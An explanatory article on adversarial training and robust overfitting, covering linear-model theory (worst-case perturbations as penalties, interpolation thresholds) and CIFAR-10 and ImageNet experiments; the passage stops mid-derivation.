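# Adversarial training as data augmentation in linear models, and how far it explains robust overfitting

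## What adversarial training, data augmentation and robust overfitting are

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little harm to its predictions. At each step, the algorithm searches near each example for the altered version on which the model currently does worst, then adjusts the model to do better on that version. The method developed in image recognition, where changes too faint for a person to notice can make an accurate classifier fail.

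Adversarial training looks like a kind of data augmentation because the model learns from altered copies of its data. Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies that keep the original's label. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, gives the example of a photograph of a poodle, which still shows a poodle after a slight rotation or shift in colour and so can be added to the training set under the same label. Augmentation of this sort normally reduces overfitting, but adversarially trained networks still overfit. Past a certain point in training, their error under attack rises on new images while it keeps falling on the training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named this robust overfitting and found that it raised error under attack on new images by 8.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs.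 Linear models are simple enough that we can work out exactly what training on worst-case copies does to them, and so check how far the comparison with augmentation explains robust overfitting.

### One image and one linear classifier

Images in the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits have 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s has one weight per pixel. It multiplies each brightness by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives w·x + b. It predicts one digit if this total is above zero and the other if it is below.

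An attack of radius ε = 0.25 may change each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.25. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.25 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.25. Together, these changes lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this attack on a logistic regression (a linear classifier fitted with a smooth loss). Its error rate on 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read the attacked digits.

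The attack moves the score much more than random noise of the same size does. If the weight on each of the 784 pixels has size 0.05, the attack moves the score by 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. Random changes of plus or minus 0.25 mostly cancel, so they typically move it by only 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35, which is 28 times less. With weights of a fixed size, the attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical effect of noise grows with the square root of that number.

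An attack with a per-pixel limit is called an ℓ∞ attack. Much of the theory uses an ℓ2 attack, which limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker then does the most damage by changing the input in the direction opposite the weight vector, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. The radii of the two attacks are not directly comparable, since a change of 0.25 in each of 784 pixels has Euclidean length 7.

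### The two training objectives

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, write the two methods side by side. With n training points xᵢ, labels yᵢ, a model f and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, the quantities to minimise are

Adversarial training: (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ))

Noise augmentation: (1/n) Σᵢ average over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δ))

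Adversarial training differs from data augmentation only in using the maximum loss over the allowed perturbations instead of the average. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe adversarial training as two nested problems: an inner maximisation, which finds the attack, and an outer minimisation, which fits the model. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it by projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. They then update the model with an ordinary training step on the perturbed input and its original label, so adversarial training can be read literally as data augmentation.

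Adversarial copies of training examples change whenever the model's weights change, whereas noisy copies come from a fixed distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to picking out the hardest cases from a set of noisy ones, and the comparison has some experimental support. An ordinary network of the type they used misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Theory about random noise therefore does not automatically apply to worst-case copies, at least for perturbations of this size.

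### Two risks and three differences

The standard risk of a model is its expected loss on new, unaltered inputs. The robust risk is its expected loss on new inputs when an attacker perturbs each one in the worst way within radius ε. The attacker can leave an input unchanged, so the robust risk is never below the standard risk. If the loss counts mistakes, both risks are error rates. For networks, a published "robust error" is the error under one particular attack, and a better attack might produce a higher error. The true worst case can be computed exactly for linear models.

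Discussions of overfitting often conflate three quantities, each a difference between two error rates. The robust generalisation gap is robust test error minus robust training error. The robust-standard gap is robust test error minus standard test error for the same model. Robust overfitting is the final robust test error minus the lowest robust test error reached during training. The invented figures below follow a single training run.

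| Stage of training | Robust training error | Robust test error | Standard test error | Robust generalisation gap | Robust-standard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 52% | 26% | 2 points | 26 points |
| Middle (best) | 38% | 45% | 19% | 7 points | 26 points |
| Final | 12% | 53% | 16% | 41 points | 37 points |

Robust overfitting in this run is 53 − 45 = 8 points. Between the early and middle stages, the generalisation gap more than triples, but the model keeps improving under attack, so there is no robust overfitting. The final generalisation gap of 41 points comes mostly from falling training error, which is harmless by itself. A run that stopped at the middle stage would still have a robust-standard gap of 26 points.

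*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the difference between the square roots of the robust and standard risks for one kind of linear model. This bound on the robust-standard gap does not show whether a model that had fitted its data less closely would have done better under attack, which is the question in robust overfitting.

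### Penalties, interpolators and margins

A ridge penalty adds λ‖w‖₂² to the loss, a term that grows with the length of the weight vector w. Suppose the training set is a single point x = (1, 2) with target 5. Minimising (5 − w·x)² + λ‖w‖₂² gives w = 5x/(5 + λ). At λ = 5, the weights are (0.5, 1) and the prediction is 2.5, half the target. As λ shrinks towards zero, the weights approach (1, 2) and the prediction approaches 5.

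A model that fits every training point exactly is an interpolator. In the example (5, 0) is one as well, and so is every other pair with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, but (1, 2) is the shortest, which makes it the minimum-norm interpolator. When there are more dimensions than training points, there are in general infinitely many interpolators, and Hastie shows that ridge regression with a vanishing penalty picks out the shortest. (He also shows that many noisy copies of each point, all with the original target, have nearly the effect of a ridge penalty.)

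In classification, a model fits a point when it predicts the correct sign, and the point usually lies some distance from the boundary. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, and the maximum-margin classifier makes it as large as possible. The robust max-margin classifier does the same for the perturbed points. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the shortest w for which y w·(x + δ) ≥ 1 at every training point and for every allowed δ. It exists only if some linear boundary separates all the perturbed points, which is easier in high dimensions. Gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss turns the weights towards this classifier, and can keep doing so long after the training error reaches zero.

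Most of the exact results are for the proportional regime, in which the number of points n and the dimension d both go to infinity while the ratio γ = d/n stays fixed. In this regime the risk, which varies from sample to sample when n is small, converges to a number that can be calculated. If d stayed fixed while n grew, a well-specified linear model would converge to the true model, and there would be no overfitting to study. The limits are also useful at ordinary sample sizes, since simulations by Donhauser and colleagues with n = 1,000 lie close to them.

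Double descent is easiest to see here. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) studies how the minimum-norm fit changes with γ. For Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction and label noise of variance 1, the noise adds γ/(1 − γ) to the risk below γ = 1. This contribution is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 9 at γ = 0.9, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1, where the model has just enough weights to fit the data. Above γ = 1 the contribution is 1/(γ − 1), which falls back to 1 at γ = 2, because the extra dimensions allow a fit with a smaller norm. Double descent describes how test error changes with model size, whereas robust overfitting is a rise in robust test error as training continues. Rice and colleagues found both in adversarially trained networks, and changing the size of the network did not remove the overfitting.

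### Consistent perturbations

So far we have assumed that altering an input does not change its true label. In a linear problem we can check this. Let the true weights be w* = (1, 0), so that the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, and let the fitted weights be (1, 0.5). The point x = (0.3, 0.2) has a true label of plus, and the model correctly predicts plus, with a score of 0.4. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.4 directly against the fitted weights moves the point to about (−0.06, 0.02), where the model predicts minus, which is also the true label there. The robust risk still counts this prediction as an error, and adversarial training would train the model to predict plus at a point whose true label is minus.

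In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer but not the true score. In a linear model, a perturbation δ changes the true score by w*·δ, so a consistent perturbation must be orthogonal to w*. In the example, a consistent attack can change only the second coordinate and needs a radius of 0.8 to flip the answer, compared with 0.36 for an unrestricted attack. In general, a consistent ℓ2 attack of radius ε exists when ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|, where w⊥ is the part of the fitted weights w orthogonal to w*. If w points exactly along w*, then w⊥ is zero and no consistent attack can flip the answer.

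Ordinary attacks can push any point closer than ε to the true boundary across it, because the ball of radius ε extends in every direction, including along w*. In the set-up of Donhauser and colleagues, the label depends on one coordinate with a standard normal distribution, which lies within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. With ε = 0.1, about 8% of the perturbed training points therefore end up with labels that are wrong under the true rule, even though the original data contain no noise. Robust overfitting may then occur because the model memorises wrong labels that the attack created. Training with consistent perturbations tests this explanation, but only in theory or simulation, since it requires knowing w*.

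### Why linear models, and what stands in for training time

Researchers use linear models because the inner maximisation has a closed form, so they can write down the worst perturbation, as with the digit, instead of searching for it. For linear regression, this leaves a convex problem with no nested maximum, as Ribeiro and colleagues stress, and researchers can compare its solution directly with that of a ridge penalty.

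Their relevance to neural networks is more debatable. Hastie and colleagues point to very large networks whose parameters hardly move from their random starting values, which makes the trained network nearly linear in those parameters. But the network is still nonlinear in its input, which is what the attacker changes, so the closed form for the attack does not carry over. Goodfellow and colleagues note another difference: a deep network can keep its output nearly constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. No linear model can do this, because it can only lower its sensitivity by changing the weights it applies everywhere.

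Robust overfitting develops over training epochs, but minimising a formula involves no epochs. A linear account therefore needs something to stand in for training time, either a penalty λ that shrinks to zero or the number of gradient steps. For squared loss, the two give similar solutions. In the one-point example, suppose gradient descent starts at w = (0, 0) and takes steps of size 0.1 on half the squared error. The first step reaches (0.5, 1), exactly the ridge solution for λ = 5. The second reaches (0.75, 1.5), the ridge solution for λ = 5/3, and the steps converge to the minimum-norm interpolator. With more than one training point the match is approximate, but stopping early still acts much like keeping a penalty. There is less evidence for adversarial logistic regression. Donhauser and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with a shrinking penalty and with more gradient steps,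 but left a proof for early stopping to later work.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the individual gradient steps, solving the inner maximisation exactly at each one. For squared loss, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it would in ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty and a step size that both change during training. Robust overfitting in the sense of Rice and colleagues cannot appear in this analysis, because each step draws a fresh data point and so there is no separate training error to keep falling.

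## The CIFAR-10 experiments that established robust overfitting

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, including cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Rice and colleagues repeated an adversarial training experiment that Mądry and colleagues had run on these images in 2017, and tracked the error on the test images throughout training.

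### The main run

The experiments used a Wide ResNet, an image-recognition network with 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design. Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. Training also used a ridge penalty, which neural-network researchers call weight decay, with λ = 0.0005 throughout.

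The attack was projected gradient descent, which could change each of the 3,072 values by up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels in an ordinary image file. It started from a random perturbation within that limit and took ten steps. Each step moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss, then cuts any total change above 8/255 back to the limit. Eight steps are enough to move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. On a linear model, the direction that increases the loss never changes, so this procedure would always reach the exact worst case, but on a network the direction can change at every step.

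Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop in the learning rate. It then rose while robust training error kept falling, and averaged 51.4% over the last five epochs.

Standard test error instead fell slightly, from 13.9% at the most robust checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to 13.4% at the end of training, so the gap between robust and standard error widened from 29.3 to 38.0 points. The extra training made the network less accurate on slightly perturbed test images but not on the original ones, and an explanation of robust overfitting has to account for this difference.

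### Other datasets, attacks and algorithms

Rice and colleagues found the same rise on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). All figures in the table are percentages, and the "best" columns are for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

| Dataset and attack | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
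|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 40.1 | 63.2 |

Robust error rose in all eight rows, but standard error fell in only five. On ImageNet, both errors rose substantially. The ImageNet figures are the least certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training networks that others had released, and the error fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. They also give three different radii for the ℓ2 attack on ImageNet, so the attack's strength is unclear.

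On CIFAR-10, robust test error rose by 8.2 points under the ℓ∞ attack and 2.7 under the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ∞ attack could change every value by 8/255, which is a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, while the ℓ2 attack had a radius of 128/255, or about 0.5. The ℓ2 run also used a smaller network, so the comparison does not show that ℓ2 training is inherently less prone to overfitting.

Other versions of adversarial training overfitted too. With a faster, single-step attack, robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Single-step training can also fail in a separate way, called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy collapses almost at once. In an example from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), it fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances standard against robust error, had a published robust error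 of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial advance on plain adversarial training. But that figure came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error reached 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same attack as TRADES, had an error of 42.3%, which showed that much of the field's apparent progress had come from when people stopped training.

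### Learning rate and network size

Robust error on CIFAR-10 began to rise just after the learning rate dropped, so Rice and colleagues tested whether the sudden drop was the cause by trying four smoother schedules, one of them 500 epochs long. The curves became smoother, but robust error still rose, and none of these schedules reached as low an error as the one with sudden drops. On SVHN, training started at a learning rate of 0.01, the rate to which the CIFAR-10 runs dropped at epoch 100, and overfitting began before any drop. A low learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the drop itself.

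A short enough schedule avoids robust overfitting. Training with the single-step attack for only 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell, ended at 53.2% robust error, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. With more epochs, the model overfit again.

Larger networks had lower robust error but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the main network lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the gap between them shrank from 8.2 to 7.0 points. The final error showed double descent as width increased. Longer training and greater width both let a network fit its data more closely, but at large widths they had opposite effects on robust error. A theory that describes a model only by a single measure of complexity cannot reproduce both effects.

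### Penalties and augmentation against early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested remedies on a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet. For early stopping, they set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust error on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. They also tried penalties on the absolute size of the weights (ℓ1) and on their squared size (ℓ2, the ridge penalty), and two common forms of augmentation. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, while mixup trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and of their labels. They also added 500,000 unlabelled images, using labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, and drew half of every training batch from them.

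The table shows each remedy at the setting that worked best for it, again in percent.

| Remedy | Robust error, final | Robust error, best | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.9 | 46.7 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 53.0 | 48.6 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 55.2 | 46.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 | 23.3 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 47.1 | 40.2 | 23.0 |

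(For the ℓ2 penalty, a second table in the same paper has a final robust error of 51.4%. The figure of 55.2% is more likely to be right, since the second table also lists a rise of 8.8 points from 46.4%.)

If early stopping and a ridge penalty are nearly interchangeable in networks, as they are in linear regression, the penalty account of adversarial training predicts that some value of λ should match early stopping even when training runs to the end. Rice and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 5, and none matched early stopping. With a small penalty, robust test error still rose late in training, while a large one kept training and test error close together but both high. Combining a penalty with early stopping hardly helped either, as the "best" column shows.

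Cutout came closer, within 2 points of early stopping, though robust error still rose during training at every patch size tested. Mixup partly suppressed the steady rise, but it ended with higher robust error than early stopping and much higher standard error. If robust overfitting were just ordinary overfitting measured under attack, these methods should have done better, since they reduce overfitting in ordinary training.

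The unlabelled images were the exception. They lowered the best robust error by more than 6 points, and robust error no longer showed a clear upward trend. However, it swung by almost 10 points between epochs, even after training error had levelled off. Because of these swings, the average final error was no better than with early stopping alone, and getting the benefit still required picking a good checkpoint.

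Later work weakens the conclusion about penalties. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with many fixed values of λ and saw the same dilemma. Small values allowed robust overfitting, large ones kept the network from fitting its training data, and even the best value they found left some overfitting. They then let λ vary. At every step they set it so that the penalty's pull on the weights was a constant fraction, 2.2%, of the pull from the loss:

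λₜ = 0.022 × ‖gradient of the loss‖ / ‖w‖

This removed the overfitting. Under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks stronger than the one Rice and colleagues used, robust error was 54.8% with the best fixed penalty and 50.0% with the adaptive penalty. Standard error also fell, from 15.7% to 12.9%, and the length of the weight vector fell from 35.6 to 7.1. Ghiasi and colleagues had applied early stopping to both networks, so the adaptive penalty improved on early stopping with a fixed penalty. The 2020 result is therefore evidence against a fixed penalty as a substitute for early stopping, but it does not settle whether large weights contribute to robust overfitting.

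*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that adversarially trained networks had larger weights than ordinary ones, even under strong weight decay. It hypothesises that a network with small weights cannot fit the attacked training images, so training ends up at large weights that generalise badly, but it presents this as untested at scale. The hypothesis seems at odds with linear regression, where larger weights let an attack change the prediction more, so adversarial training should favour small ones. However, a network's sensitivity to its input depends on how its layers combine as well as on the size of their weights.

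### Facts that a theory must reproduce

The experiments of 2020 leave seven facts for a theory of robust overfitting to explain:

1. Robust test error falls and then rises during adversarial training, while robust training error keeps falling. Ordinary training of similar networks shows no comparable rise in test error.
2. On CIFAR-10, standard test error improves slightly while robust test error gets worse.
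3. The rise occurs under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and with several versions of adversarial training.
4. It sets in once the learning rate is low, and smoother schedules do not remove it.
5. Wider networks reach lower robust error but still overfit.
6. With a fixed weight penalty, cutout or mixup, training to the end gives a higher robust error than stopping early.
7. Extra images, even with machine-assigned labels, lower the best robust error well below what early stopping achieves alone.

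### Replications in 2025 and 2026

The basic curve has been easy to reproduce. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18 again reached its best robust accuracy right after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then lost much of the gain. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a similar network for 200 epochs, and its robust error was lowest at epoch 108.

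Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the widest recent comparison in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. Two were vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The results below are for ℓ∞ training with stochastic gradient descent, the optimiser Rice and colleagues used, with accuracies converted to error percentages.

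| Network | Parameters (millions) | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Standard error, best | Standard error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 54.2 | 58.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 48 | 55.9 | 62.8 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | 193 | 58.9 | 60.8 | 24.0 | 16.4 |
| Transformer ViT-B | 86 | 69.0 | 73.9 | 35.4 | 28.4 |
| Transformer ViT-L | 303 | 65.7 | 74.4 | 29.9 | 27.7 |

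All five networks overfitted, by between 2 and 9 points, while their standard error fell. The split between standard and robust error therefore extends to transformers, and it is larger here than in 2020. The ImageNet result again differed, because both errors rose. For a ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ1 attacks (which limit the sum of the absolute changes), robust error under the ℓ∞ attack rose from 77.8% to 91.6% and standard error rose from 44.0% to 49.0%. Yan and colleagues chose their best checkpoints by robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, so their runs with ℓ2 training do not show how far robustness to ℓ2 attacks fell from its peak.

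The benefit of larger networks has held up less well, and seems to depend on how they are trained. Among the three ResNets in the table, the best robust error rises as the network grows. But with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix, both Wide ResNets did better than the ResNet-18.

The optimiser also affects how much a network overfits. On the ResNet-18, robust error rose by 4.1 points with stochastic gradient descent and by only 0.2 with Muon, but on ViT-B it rose by 4.8 points with gradient descent and 10.4 with Muon. Both optimisers minimise the same loss on the same images, so the loss alone cannot explain how much a network overfits. Yan and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss, with ℓ∞ training on Wide ResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, and found no robust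 overfitting on either. It improved on the best checkpoint from gradient descent on Wide ResNet-34-10 but fell about 3 points short of it on ViT-B.

Several other methods now reduce or remove the rise, so early stopping is no longer the only effective remedy. The 2025 work with the ResNet-18 reports no rise for BETA-AT, a variant in which the attacker and the network optimise different objectives. Wei and colleagues cite work that cut robust error on CIFAR-10 from about 59% to 52% with softened labels, which give some probability to the wrong classes. They also list two successful uses of data augmentation. Even so, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) repeats the 2020 finding that conventional penalties and augmentation do not improve on early stopping. Researchers still routinely stop early. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025),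 for example, selects its networks on 1,024 attacked validation images to avoid robust overfitting.

### The effect of the attack radius

Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting is mild at a radius of 2/255, grows worse up to 8/255, and then weakens. The rise in robust error was 5.3 points for training at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. This decline is inconsistent with an account in which a stronger attack always causes more overfitting.

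They attribute robust overfitting to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In their account, the network learns to use these features early in training. But a wheel also raises the score for the wrong vehicle, so later the network can reduce its training loss further only by relying on features specific to one class. For a radius of 8/255, a measure of how much the network's evidence for different classes overlaps fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training. At 16/255, where overfitting was weaker, it fell less, from 17.5 to 8.4. This correlation does not establish that losing shared features causes the overfitting.

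Wei and colleagues also give a linear model of the idea with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ when present and is zero when absent. The classifier gives weight w₁ to each class's own feature and w₂ to the shared ones. The true class's score exceeds another class's by w₁ times the true class's own feature plus w₂ times the feature it shares with the third class, and an ℓ∞ attack reduces this margin by 2ε(w₁ + w₂).

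The loss depends only on the closest rival class, so the shared features enter through the smaller of two random values, whose mean is μ − σ/√π. Training keeps w₂ above zero only while this mean exceeds 2ε. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, w₂ reaches zero when ε is about 0.36, while w₁ stays positive up to ε = 0.5. Yet Wei and colleagues prove that a positive w₂, up to the size of w₁, would make a correct answer under attack more likely. Minimising the robust loss can therefore discard features that would lower the robust error rate. But the model has no training sample, since it minimises the expected loss over the whole distribution, so it cannot show training error falling while test error rises.

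## Random noise and worst-case perturbations as penalties in linear regression

In linear regression, training on noisy copies of the data points and training on worst-case copies both penalize the size of the weights. The noise penalty is fixed, while the worst-case penalty also depends on how well the model currently fits.

The model predicts w·x, and its residual on training point i is rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ. Least squares minimises the mean squared residual, and each method below adds a penalty to that mean.

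### Random noise adds a ridge penalty

Suppose we add random noise δ to an input and keep its target. The residual changes from r to r − w·δ, and its square becomes r² − 2r(w·δ) + (w·δ)². If the noise has mean zero, the middle term averages to zero. If its coordinates are also independent with variance τ², the last term averages to τ²‖w‖₂². The average loss over the noise is then

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + τ²‖w‖₂²

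Training on an unlimited supply of noisy copies is therefore ridge regression with λ = τ². Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that small input noise similarly penalises neural networks whose outputs change steeply with the input.

This penalty's strength stays at τ² however well the model fits, so noise augmentation always shrinks the weights a little, and the model never quite interpolates the training data. The shrinkage can be very small in high dimensions, because noise of length ε in a random direction spreads over all d coordinates, with a variance of only ε²/d in each. For ε = 1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, τ² is about 0.0003.

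### Worst-case perturbations tie the penalty to the residuals

An attacker can change the prediction by at most ε‖w‖*, where the dual norm ‖w‖* is the largest value of w·δ over all perturbations δ of size 1. The dual norm is the Euclidean length ‖w‖₂ for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, for an ℓ∞ attack. For w = (3, −4), these are 5 and 7.

To do the most damage, the attacker moves the prediction away from the target, which adds ε‖w‖* to the absolute residual. Adversarial training therefore minimises

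(1/n) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)²

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a version of this formula for any convex loss. The perturbed predictions fill an interval, and a convex function on an interval is largest at an endpoint, so the attacker only has to compare two predictions.

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, expand the square for the ℓ∞ attack. For a general attack the expansion is

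(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖* × (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ| + ε²‖w‖*²

For an ℓ2 attack, the last term is a ridge penalty with λ = ε², which is d times the penalty from random noise of the same length. The middle term is a cross term that noise augmentation doesn't produce. It multiplies the size of the weights by the mean absolute residual, so it penalizes large weights more when the model fits badly.

At small radii, the cross term is usually the larger of the two penalties. Sabelli gives the formula for Gaussian data, where the mean absolute residual is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the root mean square residual. With a root mean square residual of 1, weights of length 1 and ε = 0.1, the cross term is 0.16 and the last term is 0.01. If the residuals shrink by a factor of 100, the cross term falls to 0.0016 and the last term stays at 0.01.

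For an ℓ2 attack, we can express the combined pull of both terms on the length of the weights as a ridge penalty of strength

λ = ε² + ε × (mean absolute residual) / ‖w‖₂

In the example, λ falls from 0.09 to about 0.011 as the residuals shrink. Sabelli finds that the same ratio of weights to residuals governs the effective penalty and step size under stochastic gradient descent. Adversarial training therefore regularises a linear model most strongly early in training, and less as the fit improves.

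### A worked example with two points

If two training points both have input 1 and their targets are 1 and 0, least squares sets the model's single weight w to the average target, 0.5.

If random noise moves each input up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, then τ² = 0.25 and the penalty is 0.25w². An attacker with radius 0.5 adds the same 0.25w² plus the cross term. For w between 0 and 1, the absolute residuals are 1 − w and w, which average 0.5, so the cross term is 2 × 0.5 × w × 0.5 = 0.5w.

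| Training method | Penalty for w between 0 and 1 | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | none | 0.5 |
| Random changes of ±0.5 | 0.25w² | 0.4 |
| Worst-case changes of up to 0.5 | 0.25w² + 0.5w | 0.2 |

A ridge penalty would need λ = 1.5, six times the strength of the noise penalty, to bring the weight down to 0.2.

Plain data augmentation can give the same answer as adversarial training. At w = 0.2, the model predicts 0.2 for both points, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. The attacker therefore lowers the first input to 0.5 and raises the second to 1.5. Ordinary least squares on the perturbed points (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 0) gives

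w = (0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0) / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.2

The same holds for any ℓ2 attack if the solution has a nonzero weight vector and a nonzero error on every training point. At the minimum, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to w is the same whether the perturbations adjust to w or stay fixed. The adversarial solution is therefore also the least-squares solution for its own perturbed points, and in that sense adversarial training is least squares on a fixed augmented set.

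The analogy does not hold because the augmented set depends on the solution, so nobody can build it in advance. Alternating between perturbing the data and refitting the model may also fail to converge. Consider a single point with input 1 and target 1, again with ε = 0.5. If w is slightly below 1, the prediction is too low, so the attacker lowers the input to 0.5, and least squares on (0.5, 1) gives w = 2. The prediction is now too high, so the attacker raises the input to 1.5, and refitting gives w = 2/3. That prediction is too low again, so the weight keeps alternating between 2 and 2/3.

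The adversarial objective for this point, (|1 − w| + 0.5|w|)², has its minimum at w = 1. The residual there is zero, so raising and lowering the input increase the loss equally. A fixed augmented set containing both copies gives the same solution if the raised copy has a quarter of the weight and the lowered copy has three quarters. Equal weights, which correspond to random noise, give w = 0.8.

### The interpolation threshold

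At w = 1 the model fits its training point exactly, although the attacker can move the input by half its size. In a 2022 preprint, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön showed that this happens more generally, and with Bach they found the exact condition in 2023. When the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as training points, adversarial training returns the minimum-norm interpolator for attack radii up to a threshold, but not above it. The norm being minimized is the dual of the norm that bounds the attack.

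For Section 1's single point, x = (1, 2) with target 5, the best weights under an ℓ2 attack are a multiple of x, so a model that predicts a has weights of length a/√5. The square root of the objective is then (5 − a) + εa/√5 for a between 0 and 5, which is a straight line in a. If ε is below √5, or about 2.24, the line slopes downwards and the minimum is at a = 5, where the model interpolates with weights (1, 2). If ε is above √5, the line slopes upwards and the minimum is at a = 0, where all weights are zero. The solution therefore jumps as ε passes √5, whereas the ridge regression prediction, 25/(5 + λ), falls smoothly as λ grows.

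Under an ℓ∞ attack, adversarial training on the same point returns (0, 2.5), the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, for every radius below 2. When the radius is small enough for the model to interpolate, the interpolator it reaches therefore depends on the shape of the attack and not on the radius.

The proof for many points compares two small changes. All interpolators have zero residuals, so their objective is ε²‖w‖*², and the minimum-norm interpolator has the lowest value among them at every radius. Let N be its norm. Another model could do better only by missing some targets slightly in return for smaller weights. If the norm falls by a small amount t, the objective changes by approximately

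2εN × (mean absolute residual − εt)

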